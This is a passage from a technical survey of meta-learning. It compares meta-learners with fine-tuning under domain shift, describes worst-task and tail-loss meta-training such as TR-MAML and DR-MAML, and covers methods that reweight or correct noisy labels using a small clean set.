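Chen and colleagues (2019) attribute few-shot learners' poor performance under domain shift to a lack of adaptation. ProtoNet and MatchingNet don't retrain anything on the support set, and MAML takes only a few steps. Giving MAML 100 steps and MatchingNet a newly trained classifier markedly improved both when they were trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CUB. Training a new classifier for ProtoNet sometimes made it worse when the domains were similar.

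Guo and colleagues suggest that meta-training fits the learner too closely to the practice tasks. In an experiment that supports this, they applied a nearest-prototype rule much like ProtoNet's to an ordinarily pretrained network. It averaged 65.9% over the 12 combinations, about six points more than ProtoNet and only a little less than fine-tuning with a linear classifier. The features therefore seem to have mattered more than the rule for using them.

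According to the related idea of feature reuse, a learner like MAML does well on a new task mainly because its features already suit the task, and the inner loop does little more than refit the last layer. If so, ordinary pretraining might produce equally reusable features. Triantafillou and colleagues tested something close to this by training networks in the ordinary way and then classifying with the rules of ProtoNet, MatchingNet or Proto-MAML. Meta-training usually gave a small benefit over these networks when ImageNet was the only source of training data, but with data from eight collections the benefit often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes hurt performance.

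It is less clear how much the features have to change for a new kind of image. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, the first layer changed most, which they take as a sign that early layers need adjusting. But fine-tuning only the last layer of the pretrained network worked just as well, averaging 67.4% against 67.2% for fine-tuning every layer.

The practice tasks may also be too alike. The 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet allow more than seven million different sets of five classes, but all use the same sort of photograph. If this lack of variety were the main problem, training on more collections should improve accuracy on unseen ones. Triantafillou and colleagues kept traffic signs and MSCOCO out of training. Training on eight collections instead of ImageNet alone raised Proto-MAML's accuracy from 48.8% to 52.4% on traffic signs but lowered it from 43.7% to 41.7% on MSCOCO.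 MAML's accuracy fell by about eight points on traffic signs and about six on MSCOCO. This isn't a clean test of variety, because sampling evenly from eight collections also left fewer practice tasks from ImageNet, which is probably the collection most like MSCOCO.

### Objections to the comparisons

Some differences in network, data and tuning put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues (2019) raised their baseline's accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5% by adding random crops, flips and colour changes, which they found earlier papers had left out. Other differences made meta-learning look worse. Shortly before publication, Triantafillou and colleagues considerably improved MAML's results by using a larger inner-loop step, as a reader had suggested. They also found that MAML gained more than the other meta-learners from starting with pretrained weights.

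Meta-learning and fine-tuning can be combined. *SB-MTL* (2020) combines MAML, fine-tuning and a learned comparison module, and averages 74.1% on Guo's benchmark, 5.9 points more than the best single fine-tuned model. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) reaches 73.8% by including fine-tuning in the practice tasks and adding altered copies of images. That paper credits the altered copies with much of the gain when examples are few, so not all of the method's lead over the benchmark's plain fine-tuning comes from meta-learning.

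Even so, the field mostly moved toward fine-tuning. *ReFine* (2022) gives the results on Guo's benchmark as the reason later cross-domain methods start from ordinary pretraining.

### Random changes to the features

Another response is to make the practice tasks more varied without collecting new data. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation*, add layers that randomly rescale and shift the network's internal features during training. For a feature z, the layer outputs

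ẑ = γz + β,

where γ comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and β from one with mean 0. If z = 2, γ = 1.2 and β = −0.3, the output is 2.1. The intention is that a learner used to such changes will cope better when a new domain changes the features.

Choosing how much γ and β should vary is difficult. With several training domains, an outer loop can learn their standard deviations, written ψ here.

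1. Choose one training domain to act as familiar and another to act as new.
2. Update the model's parameters θ on a task from the familiar domain, with the random layers switched on: θ′ = θ − α∇L_familiar(θ, ψ).
3. Switch the layers off and compute the loss L_new(θ′) on a task from the other domain.
4. Change ψ so as to lower L_new(θ′).

This is the trial step of MLDG again, but the outer loop tunes the simulated shift as MetaReg's tunes a penalty.

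Tseng and colleagues report consistent gains across five collections of ordinary photographs, with further gains from learning ψ. Later comparisons used the version with hand-set ψ and a single training domain. In figures collected in *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift* (Tian and Gao, 2021), the layers raise a graph-network learner's accuracy from 62.3% to 67.0% on CUB and from 44.3% to 44.9% on car models, both with five examples per class. The CUB result is close to the fine-tuning baseline of Chen and colleagues (2019), though that baseline used a deeper network.

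On Guo's four collections, the layers lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 56.7% for ProtoNet, from 54.5% to 52.6% for RelationNet (which learns its own comparison rule) and from 50.2% to 46.6% for MatchingNet. With the layers, ProtoNet was 10.5 points behind fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues could not test the learned version because their benchmark has only one training domain.

### Shifts chosen to be difficult

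Tian and Gao also rescale and shift features, but they search for changes that make the task harder. Their objective is

min over θ of max over P of { average query loss under P − λD(P, P₀) },

where P₀ is the distribution of the training images and P is a shifted version of it. D measures how far the shift moves the features, and λ sets the price of moving them. Without this penalty, the search could destroy the features altogether. The search makes up new tasks, whereas worst-task training gives more weight to difficult tasks that already exist, and it works on features, whereas the usual attack on a few-shot learner alters the pixels of its images.

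Each iteration uses three tasks from mini-ImageNet.

1. On the first task, adjust the scale and shift in the direction that raises the query loss minus the penalty.
2. Apply the adjusted scale and shift to both the support and the query set of the second task.
3. Update the learner to lower its query loss on the altered second task and the unaltered third task together. The same update improves the starting values of the scale and shift.

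At test time, the learned starting values stay in the network as an extra layer. The next table shows 5-shot accuracy in percent without and with the method. ANIL is a version of MAML whose inner loop updates only the last layer, and R2D2 fits a ridge regression to the support features. The fine-tuning figures come from Guo and colleagues, who used the same type of network.

| Learner | Cars | ISIC | ChestX |
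|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 42.8 → 43.1 | 39.9 → 41.5 | 25.0 → 25.4 |
| ANIL | 28.8 → 44.3 | 27.9 → 41.8 | 20.9 → 25.0 |
| R2D2 | 49.5 → 51.6 | 42.8 → 47.6 | 25.9 → 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | – | 48.1 | 26.0 |

ANIL's gains are huge mostly because it started close to guessing, and it ended about level with ProtoNet. R2D2's gain of 4.8 points on skin lesions is more impressive. Tian and Gao compare it with frozen pretrained features, which reach 43.6%, and conclude that their method can do much better than pretraining. But compared with full fine-tuning, R2D2 is half a point behind on skin lesions and half a point ahead on X-rays, and the differences are just as small with 20 examples per class. The adversarial shifts therefore brought R2D2 about level with fine-tuning but not clearly ahead of it.

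The method also helped on sine waves. Training waves had heights of up to 3, while test waves had heights between 3 and 5 and phases outside the training range. With five labelled points per wave, the shifts cut MAML's squared error from 3.56 to 1.71 and ANIL's from 4.26 to 1.89. ANIL's larger error without the shifts fits the feature-reuse account, since ANIL can't change its features when they don't suit the task, though the two learners also used different step sizes. The test suits the method unusually well because a network can make a taller wave just by rescaling its last features, whereas rescaling features learned from everyday photographs won't teach it what a diseased lung looks like.

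### Earthquake signals

The evidence so far concerns images. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* examines the same question for ground vibrations, where a model must decide whether a five-second recording contains an earthquake. The researchers simulated earthquakes under 243 combinations of source and underground structure, mixed them with real background noise, and treated each combination as a task. They held out 102 tasks that networks represented differently from the rest. A second test used real earthquakes in 35 groups, sorted by how strongly the signal stood out from the noise.

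The researchers compared first-order MAML and Reptile, a simpler first-order method, with ordinary training on the pooled tasks. They then fine-tuned all three models for up to 20 steps on each test task. They varied the network size, the number of training examples per task and the number of examples for fine-tuning.

- *Where meta-learning helped.* It adapted in fewer steps and overfitted less, especially with small networks or few examples. On the real earthquakes, it did as well as ordinary training or better in nearly every setting.
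- *Where ordinary training caught up.* With larger networks and more examples for fine-tuning, the methods performed about the same. On the simulated test tasks, the order depended on the setting.
- *Where training from scratch won.* On the real earthquakes, a new model for each test task beat both approaches when there was plenty of training data. The researchers suspect that long training on other data makes a model harder to move to a very different task.

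These accuracies are the best that each model reached at any point in fine-tuning. This probably overstates how well ordinary training would do in practice, because its accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell, and someone with five labelled recordings and no validation data wouldn't know when to stop. But even the largest network was small by current standards, so the study can't show whether meta-learning keeps any advantage with large ones.

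Choosing practice tasks for variety instead of uniformly made them less similar to the simulated test tasks, where accuracy fell, and more similar to the real earthquakes, where accuracy rose. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two test sets, but it agrees with the mixed results of adding collections in Meta-Dataset.

### Large pretrained models

*Florence* (2021), a large vision model pretrained on far more images than mini-ImageNet contains, outperforms Guo's fine-tuned ResNet-10 on most of Guo's benchmark. After fine-tuning on five examples per class, it reaches 97.7% on crop diseases, 90.0% on satellite images and 57.1% on skin lesions, which is 8 to 11 points higher than the ResNet-10. On chest X-rays it reaches only 29.3%, rising to 42.8% with 50 examples per class. Because Florence is both a larger network and trained on more data, the comparison doesn't show whether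 size or data helped.

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the same four test collections. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) still train first on mini-ImageNet's 64 classes, and *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) also uses mini-ImageNet as its source domain. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) uses no source data and fine-tunes a pretrained model directly on the new task. It also uses class descriptions written by language models, such as one of melanoma as an irregular mole with several colours. The practice tasks were supposed to teach a model to work out which features matter, but a description like this can provide that information before the model sees any labelled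 examples.

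## Training for the worst tasks instead of the average task

The meta-learners described so far minimize the average loss over their practice tasks. A low average can hide very poor results on rare kinds of task. Some researchers have therefore changed the objective so that training concentrates on the tasks where the adapted learner does worst.

### Average, largest and tail loss

Let ℓ(τ, θ) be the query loss on task τ after the learner adapts from the starting parameters θ. There are two main alternatives to minimizing its mean over the task distribution.

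- *Largest loss.* Choose θ to minimize the maximum of ℓ(τ, θ) over all tasks τ. This is a minimax objective.
- *Tail loss.* Choose a level α between 0 and 1, and minimize the mean loss of the worst 1 − α of tasks. This mean is the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α. The tail begins at the value at risk, VaR_α, which is the smallest number l such that at least a share α of tasks have a loss of l or less.

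At α = 0 the tail loss is the ordinary mean, and it approaches the largest loss as α approaches 1.

Suppose there are ten equally common tasks. After adapting, learner A has a loss of 0.2 on eight of them and 1.0 on the other two, while learner B has a loss of 0.4 on all ten.

| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tasks | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the worst half | 0.52 | 0.40 |
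| Mean of the worst fifth | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Largest loss | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A is better on average, but B is better by every other measure in the table. They tie at 0.40 on the worst eight tasks, so A is better only if the tail includes more than eight.

B's advantage is that its average stays the same however common each task is. If A's two difficult tasks grew from 20% to 25% of all tasks, A's average would rise to 0.40, the same as B's, and at 50% it would be 0.60. In general, the largest loss on any task equals the highest average loss over all possible mixes of the tasks. CVaR_α equals the highest average loss over mixes in which no task becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as common as before. For the worst fifth of tasks (α = 0.8), that limit is five times.

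### Two algorithms

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, adapted MAML to minimize the largest loss across tasks. Their algorithm, TR-MAML, gives every task a weight. The weights start equal and sum to 1. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of tasks, all equally likely, and take the usual inner step on each.
2. Update the starting parameters to lower the query losses, multiplying each task's gradient by its weight.
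3. Add a small multiple of each task's query loss to its weight.
4. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that they add up to 1 again and none is negative.

For learner A, with all ten tasks in the batch and a multiple of 0.05, step 3 raises the weights from 0.1 to 0.11 for the easy tasks and 0.15 for the difficult ones. The total is now 1.18, so step 4 subtracts 0.018 from each weight, leaving 0.092 and 0.132. The difficult tasks keep gaining weight until their losses fall. Because each task needs its own weight, Collins and colleagues group similar problems into one task, such as all sine waves of nearly the same height.

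Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, minimize the tail loss instead. Their algorithm, DR-MAML, relies on the identity

CVaR_α = min over ξ of { ξ + mean of max(ℓ − ξ, 0) / (1 − α) },

where VaR_α is a value of ξ that gives the minimum. For learner A and the worst fifth, ξ = 0.2 gives 0.2 + 0.16/0.2 = 1.0, as in the table. Tasks with a loss below ξ contribute nothing to the second term, so they have no gradient. DR-MAML therefore adapts to a batch of tasks, ranks them by query loss, and updates the starting parameters using only the worst 1 − α of them. With α = 0.7 and a batch of 50, it trains on 15 tasks and discards 35. In reinforcement learning, *Fast and Robust* (2025) links the same objective to methods that give priority to the hardest environments.

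### Results on average and worst tasks

Both papers tested their algorithms on sine waves. Training used 95 tasks with wave heights up to 1.05 and five with heights close to 5, while testing used 490 tasks covering all heights from 0.1 to 5. They also used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in which each alphabet is a task and the test alphabets are new. Wang and colleagues added mini-ImageNet, with eight training tasks and four test tasks. Each cell of the table gives the average over test tasks, then the result on the worst one.

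| Test | MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points (squared error) | 1.02 / 3.89 | 1.09 / 2.82 | 0.89 / 2.91 |
| Sine waves, 10 points (squared error) | 0.66 / 2.57 | 0.77 / 1.68 | 0.54 / 1.70 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot (% correct) | 67.6 / 49.7 | 74.3 / 58.4 | 74.6 / 51.0 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot (% correct) | 46.6 / 44.7 | 48.5 / 45.9 | 49.4 / 47.1 |

On sine waves, TR-MAML performs slightly worse than MAML on average but has a much smaller worst error, although with three runs their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Wang and colleagues give TR-MAML's worst 5-point error as 2.28, while Collins and colleagues report 2.82. The other figures match, so two digits were probably swapped. If so, DR-MAML's worst error is about the same as TR-MAML's.

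DR-MAML also improves average performance, although it doesn't optimize for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness helps when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Waves higher than 1.05 make up 5% of training tasks but about 80% of test tasks, so doing better on high waves also improves the test average.

The Omniglot gains are harder to interpret because MAML sampled alphabets in proportion to the number of different problems each can supply, while TR-MAML sampled them uniformly. An alphabet with 40 characters contains about 2.6 million times as many sets of 20 characters as an alphabet with 25, so MAML must have trained almost entirely on the largest alphabets. Its accuracy on the worst training alphabet was 33.9%, compared with 82.4% for TR-MAML. Uniform sampling alone might have closed much of this gap, but Collins and colleagues did not run MAML that way. The difference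 in sampling is much smaller in 5-way problems, and so is the gain on the worst test alphabet, where accuracy was 82.5% with MAML and 85.3% with TR-MAML. Average accuracy was slightly lower with TR-MAML, at 93.1% compared with 93.5%.

### Known tasks in new proportions

The main objection to both objectives is that they only reweight the training tasks. This protects against a change in how often known tasks occur, but it doesn't limit the loss on a new task. If an eleventh task appeared in the earlier example, learner B's loss on it could be anything. Tian and Gao's adversarial shifts, by contrast, create new tasks.

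Collins and colleagues prove a bound for new tasks, but only for mixtures of the training tasks. It covers a task that takes some of its problems from the Greek alphabet and others from the Hebrew one, if both were in training. It does not cover an unfamiliar alphabet, or a wave of height 3 when all the training waves have heights below 1.05 or above 4.95. The bound therefore does not guarantee the gains measured on new alphabets and on waves of medium height.

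A guarantee that extends to new tasks has to assume something about them. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) considers the worst loss over all task distributions within a distance ρ of a chosen one. To make the analysis possible, it assumes a linear transformer and tasks whose parameters follow a normal distribution. Under the training distribution it assumes, every test task has some chance of appearing, though that chance can be extremely small.

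### Tests on unfamiliar signals

Supporters of the tail objective can reply that it has helped on data unlike the training data. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, tested this on predicting how a physical system responds to an input signal. Their learner is a transformer with about 5.5 million parameters. It reads 400 time steps of a system's input and output as the support set, then predicts 100 steps of output for another input without changing its weights.

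The training systems were simulated chains of a linear filter, a nonlinear function and another linear filter, all driven by white noise. After 100,000 ordinary iterations, the researchers continued training for 700,000 more in two ways. Standard training generated 32 systems per iteration and used them all, while tail training generated 80 and used the 32 with the highest loss.

With equal numbers of iterations, tail training cut the average error by about 20% on white noise and 14% on multisine signals, which are sums of sine waves with random phases. It cut the error by only 4% on random binary signals, which switch between two values. The researchers then trained the standard model for longer, first to match tail training's running time and then to match the number of systems it generated. Each cell gives the average error over 20,000 systems, followed by the average over the worst 40%.

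| Test input | Standard, 0.7 million iterations | Standard, equal time | Standard, equal data | Tail training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.088 / 0.173 | 0.075 / 0.141 | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.070 / 0.129 |
| Multisine | 0.151 / 0.292 | 0.132 / 0.253 | 0.119 / 0.232 | 0.130 / 0.240 |
| Random binary | 0.232 / 0.604 | 0.342 / 0.810 | 0.365 / 0.854 | 0.223 / 0.547 |

When both methods used the same number of generated systems, standard training did better on white noise and multisine signals, even on the worst 40%. The extra data therefore explains much of tail training's advantage at equal iterations. If simulated systems are easy to generate and the test inputs resemble the training inputs, it seems better to train on all of them.

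Random binary signals are the exception, because the standard model got much worse on them with longer training. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to meta-overfitting, in which the model became too specialized in white noise. But the standard model was nearly as good as the tail-trained one after 700,000 iterations, so stopping early would have avoided most of the decline. They didn't run tail training for longer, which might have caused overfitting too.

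These tests are only moderately far from training. The multisine and binary tests change the input signal but keep the same class of systems. Silverbox, a benchmark of recordings from a real system, changes both, although Rufolo and colleagues say its inputs are close to white noise. With the same number of training iterations, tail training reduced the error on Silverbox by 10% for a multisine signal and 8% for a signal of growing amplitude. When that signal grew beyond the amplitudes in the context data, the error over the whole recording fell by less than 1%.

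The size of the tail also matters. Training on the worst 20% of systems instead of the worst 40% lowered the tail error on binary signals from 0.547 to 0.492, but raised the average error from 0.223 to 0.252, which is higher than the average error of standard training after the same number of iterations.

### Noisy estimates of the tail

An algorithm that finds the worst tasks in a small batch will often miss the worst tasks overall. For learner A, 20% of tasks have a loss of 1.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.2. In a batch of five tasks, the worst fifth is a single task. About 33% of these batches contain no difficult task, so the algorithm trains on an easy one. The estimated tail loss averages about 0.74, although the true value is 1.0. With a batch of 50, it averages about 0.91.

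Errors in the threshold matter more when the tail is narrow. Wang and colleagues show that an error of δ in the threshold, VaR_α, can shift the estimated objective by up to δ(2 − α)/(1 − α). This bound is 3δ for the worst half of tasks and 21δ for the worst 5%. As batch size grew, DR-MAML's average error on sine waves fell and then rose.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, estimate the threshold from a smoothed version of the batch's losses. The smoothed estimate was more accurate on sine waves. On mini-ImageNet, it raised average test accuracy from 49.4% to 49.9% and worst-task accuracy from 47.1% to 47.2%. They attribute the modest effect to the small batches. They also note that training on the worst half requires evaluating twice as many tasks per update, which takes more time and memory.

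### Tasks with wrong labels

A task can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. If the query labels of a two-class task are random, no learner can achieve an expected log loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. If one of ten tasks is like this, the largest loss can't fall below 0.69, so reducing the loss on the other nine from 0.69 to 0.1 doesn't improve the minimax objective.

Tail loss is less extreme but has the same weakness. The worst fifth of the ten tasks would consist of the mislabelled task and one other, so half of the training signal would come from random labels, compared with a tenth under the ordinary mean. None of the experiments above included mislabelled tasks, so they don't show how much this hurts performance. Tasks worth practising and tasks with wrong labels can both have a high loss, so the learner needs other evidence to separate them, such as a set of examples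 known to be labelled correctly.

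## Weighting noisy training labels with a small clean set

A clean set can help separate mislabeled examples from merely difficult ones. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) used one to decide how much each noisy example should count in training.

The objective contains two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the parameters θ that minimize the weighted loss Σ wᵢfᵢ(θ), where fᵢ is the loss on noisy example i and wᵢ is its weight. The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the trained network has the lowest loss on the clean set. An exact solution would require training a whole network for every set of weights, so the algorithm estimates the effect of the weights after only one training step.

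1. Draw a batch of noisy examples and a batch from the clean set.
2. Take a trial step on the weighted noisy examples, θ′ = θ − η Σ wᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of fᵢ and η is the learning rate. The weights start at zero, so θ′ equals θ, but the software records how θ′ would move if a weight changed.
3. Compute the clean loss C(θ′) and its derivative with respect to each weight.
4. Make each weight proportional to minus its derivative, replace negative weights with zero, and rescale the weights in the batch to sum to 1.
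5. Return to θ and take the real step with these weights.

The derivative in step 3 has a simple form. Raising wᵢ by a small amount moves θ′ by −ηgᵢ times that amount, so by the chain rule

∂C(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −η gᵢ·g_clean,

where g_clean is the gradient of the clean loss at θ′. MLDG's expansion contains the same kind of dot product, but here it gives more weight to examples whose gradients agree with the clean set's. Ren and colleagues estimate that the extra passes make training take about three times as long.

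### Which examples gain weight

Suppose η = 0.1 and g_clean = (1, 0).

| Noisy example | Gradient gᵢ | Derivative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, common kind | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.08 | Rises |
| Wrong label | (−0.9, 0.1) | +0.09 | Falls |
| Correct label, rare group | (−0.1, 1) | +0.01 | Falls |

The third example is correctly labelled, but step 4 gives it a weight of zero, the same as the mislabelled example. A gentler rule might start all three weights at 0.5 and subtract the derivative, which gives 0.58, 0.41 and 0.49. But the weight of the third, rare example would still reach zero after 50 iterations if its derivative stayed the same.

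The problem is the makeup of the clean set. If half of it came from the rare group, with a gradient of (0, 1), the average gradient would be g_clean = (0.5, 0.5). The three derivatives would then be −0.05, +0.04 and −0.045, and the rare example would gain weight. A clean set therefore needs examples from the rare groups as well as correct labels. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten 4s and 9s. When the 9s outnumbered the 4s by 200 to 1, the error rate rose by only about 2% with a balanced clean set of ten images.

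In a fully connected layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity of their error signals. A noisy image therefore gains weight if it resembles clean images and its label requires the same correction to the network. A dog labelled "truck" loses weight because it resembles the clean dogs but its label requires the opposite correction. For an image unlike anything in the clean set, the product is near zero, and its sign is weak evidence of whether the label is right.

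### The first results, and random weights

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 40% of the training labels corrupted. One test changed these labels to random other classes and used a clean set of 1,000 images. The other changed them all to a single "background" class and used a clean set of ten images per class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

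| Training | Random, CIFAR-10 | Random, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| ERM, then fine-tuning on the clean set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

The random weights come from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, so about half of each batch gets zero weight regardless of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, they gain 18 points over ERM without using the clean set, while learned weights gain 19. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights act as a strong regularizer, making it harder for the network to memorize individual labels. Background noise is a better test of the learned weights because random ones help much less there. Even so, stopping ERM early and then fine-tuning it on the clean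 set reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points below the learned weights, and was about four points behind them on CIFAR-100.

The clean set could be very small. In another CIFAR-10 test, with 40% of the labels flipped to one class, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 images brought no gain. Fine-tuning on the clean set needed about 1,000 images to match the weighting method. Training on 1,000 clean images alone gives a far lower accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10, so most of what the network learns still comes from the noisy data.

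### A learned function from loss to weight

Ren's algorithm recalculates weights for each batch, so an example's weight can fluctuate during training. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the free weights with a small network V, which has one hidden layer of 100 units and maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1.

Meta-Weight-Net learns a function V that maps a training example's loss to its weight. Researchers had previously designed such functions by hand, giving high-loss examples more weight to handle rare classes and less weight to handle noisy labels. Meta-Weight-Net fits V using a clean set that is also balanced across classes. Each iteration takes a trial step on the weighted examples, adjusts V to lower the loss on the clean set after that step, and then trains the classifier with the new weights.

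The change in V depends on the same dot products as before, so V rises at a given loss if the noisy examples with that loss mostly have gradients that agree with g_clean. With 40% random noise, the learned curve fell as the loss rose. It rose with the loss when the labels were correct but some classes were rare. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping images with labels taken from sellers' text, the curve rose and then fell. Examples with a moderate loss apparently helped most, and those with a very high loss were more likely to be mislabelled.

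Sharing one function makes the weights more stable. In a plot of ten mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the weights settled under Meta-Weight-Net but kept fluctuating under learning to reweight. However, any two examples with the same loss get the same weight. If the mislabelled example and the rare one in the table above both had a loss of 2, V could not favour one over the other. *CMW-Net* (2022) later made the weighting function class-aware.

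Shu and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in the tests below. Under class-dependent noise, each class's wrong labels came from two other classes. Gold loss correction (GLC), a method from 2018, uses the clean set to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others, and adjusts the loss accordingly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data and noise | ERM | Learning to reweight | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
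|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 40% | 68.1 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random 60% | 53.1 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 20% | 76.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 70.8 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, random 40% | 51.1 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, random 60% | 30.9 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 20% | 50.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
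| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 43.0 | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

Meta-Weight-Net leads in every row except the two with 40% class-dependent noise. GLC's advantage there makes sense because it can learn that images labelled "cat" are often dogs, which Meta-Weight-Net cannot express because it weights examples by their loss alone. The biggest gain is on CIFAR-100 with 60% random noise. Shu and colleagues describe it as more than 15%, but that is a relative difference, and the lead over GLC is eight percentage points.

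Weighting reduced accuracy when all the labels were correct. On CIFAR-100 with the larger of the two networks, ERM scored 80.0%, Meta-Weight-Net 78.8% and learning to reweight 73.0%. On Clothing1M, where the label noise is natural, Meta-Weight-Net scored 73.7% and ERM 68.9%.

### Correcting labels instead of weighting them

Reweighting can at most remove a mislabeled example from training. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021) try to keep the image and replace its label. A correction network takes the image's features and noisy label and outputs a probability for every class. The classifier trains on these probabilities, and the outer loop adjusts the correction network to lower the classifier's loss on the clean set.

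Correction can be seen as weighting with one weight for each possible label. The classifier's loss on an image is Σ q_c × (loss if the label were c), where q_c is the probability the correction network assigns to class c. By the same derivation, the derivative of the clean loss with respect to q_c is −η times the dot product of g_clean and the gradient of the loss for label c.

Suppose a two-class logistic model gives the wrong label of the earlier mislabelled example a probability of 10%. The gradient is (−0.9, 0.1) for the wrong label and about (0.1, −0.01) for the other label. The derivatives are +0.09 for the wrong label and −0.01 for the other, so the outer loop shifts probability toward the correct label. Unlike example weights, these probabilities always sum to 1, so the correction network can spread them over several classes when the correct class is uncertain, but it can't drop an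 image altogether.

One trial step is a poor guide to the result of training on the corrected labels, so Zheng and colleagues base each outer update on five. To avoid storing all five copies of the model, they reuse the previous outer gradient and approximate the Hessian with the identity matrix. Using more steps improved accuracy when more than 60% of the labels were noisy and made little difference below that. They also add part of each clean batch to the classifier's training data.

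Their main results average over two types of noise, random and flipped, at ten rates each, up to 100%. Results at individual rates appear only as curves. The last three rows of the table are text-classification tasks using BERT.

| Data | Meta-Weight-Net | GLC | Meta Label Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| News topics (AG) | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
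| Yelp reviews | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| Yahoo questions | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |

Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy drops steeply on very noisy data, which largely explains its low averages. In its original paper, it scored between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 with up to 60% noise. Extreme noise rates also favour correcting labels over weighting examples. If every dog were labelled "cat", a corrector could learn to change the labels back, but no weighting could recover them. GLC also benefits from this, and it nearly equals Meta Label Correction on CIFAR-10. Meta Label Correction's larger leads over GLC on CIFAR-100 and the Yahoo questions are better evidence that a corrector should use each input, since GLC estimates only one set of error rates for the whole data set.

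On Clothing1M, Meta Label Correction reached 75.8% accuracy, two points more than Meta-Weight-Net. But Meta Label Correction used the 50,000 images in the data set's clean training split, while the 73.72% listed for Meta-Weight-Net matches the figure Shu and colleagues reported with 7,000 clean images. The extra clean images may account for some of the difference.

### Why weighting may only delay memorization

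Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved results that cast doubt on the whole approach. They argue that when a model has more parameters than training examples, weights affect the course of training but not the final model. They wrote about domain shift, but the mathematics applies to any method that multiplies each example's loss by a weight.

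A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows why. The first example has input (1, 0, 0) and label +1. The second has input (0, 1, 0) and label −1, but its true label is +1. The parameters start at zero, the loss is half the squared error, and η = 0.1.

- With a weight of 1 on the mislabelled example, each step closes 10% of the gap between the prediction and the wrong label. The model is halfway to the wrong label after 7 steps.
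- With a weight of 0.1, each step closes 1% of the gap, and the model is halfway there after 69 steps.
- With a weight of 0, the prediction never moves.

Either positive weight leads to the same final model, which has memorized the wrong label. The general proof for linear models rests on the same observation. Every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters can only move in the directions those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters that training can reach fits every label. Any weighted training that drives the error to zero must end at those parameters, as empirical risk minimization (ERM) does.

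Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The difference between the outputs of weighted training and ERM shrinks to zero as width grows. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that gives the same separating boundary, whatever the example weights. A penalty on moving away from the starting parameters changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to leave substantial training error.

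The proof that training reaches this point assumes that every weight settles at a value above zero and that training runs for a very long time. The second assumption is less worrying for label noise than for domain shift, because a good learner shouldn't fit all the training labels anyway. Stopping early or using a strong penalty sacrifices only a close fit to those labels, which one would want to avoid. Learning to reweight violates the first assumption because it sets some weights to exactly zero. Meta-Weight-Net's weights can get close to zero but never reach it, so if they settle, the objection applies to that method, at least for the idealized models that the theorems cover.

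### Three phases of training

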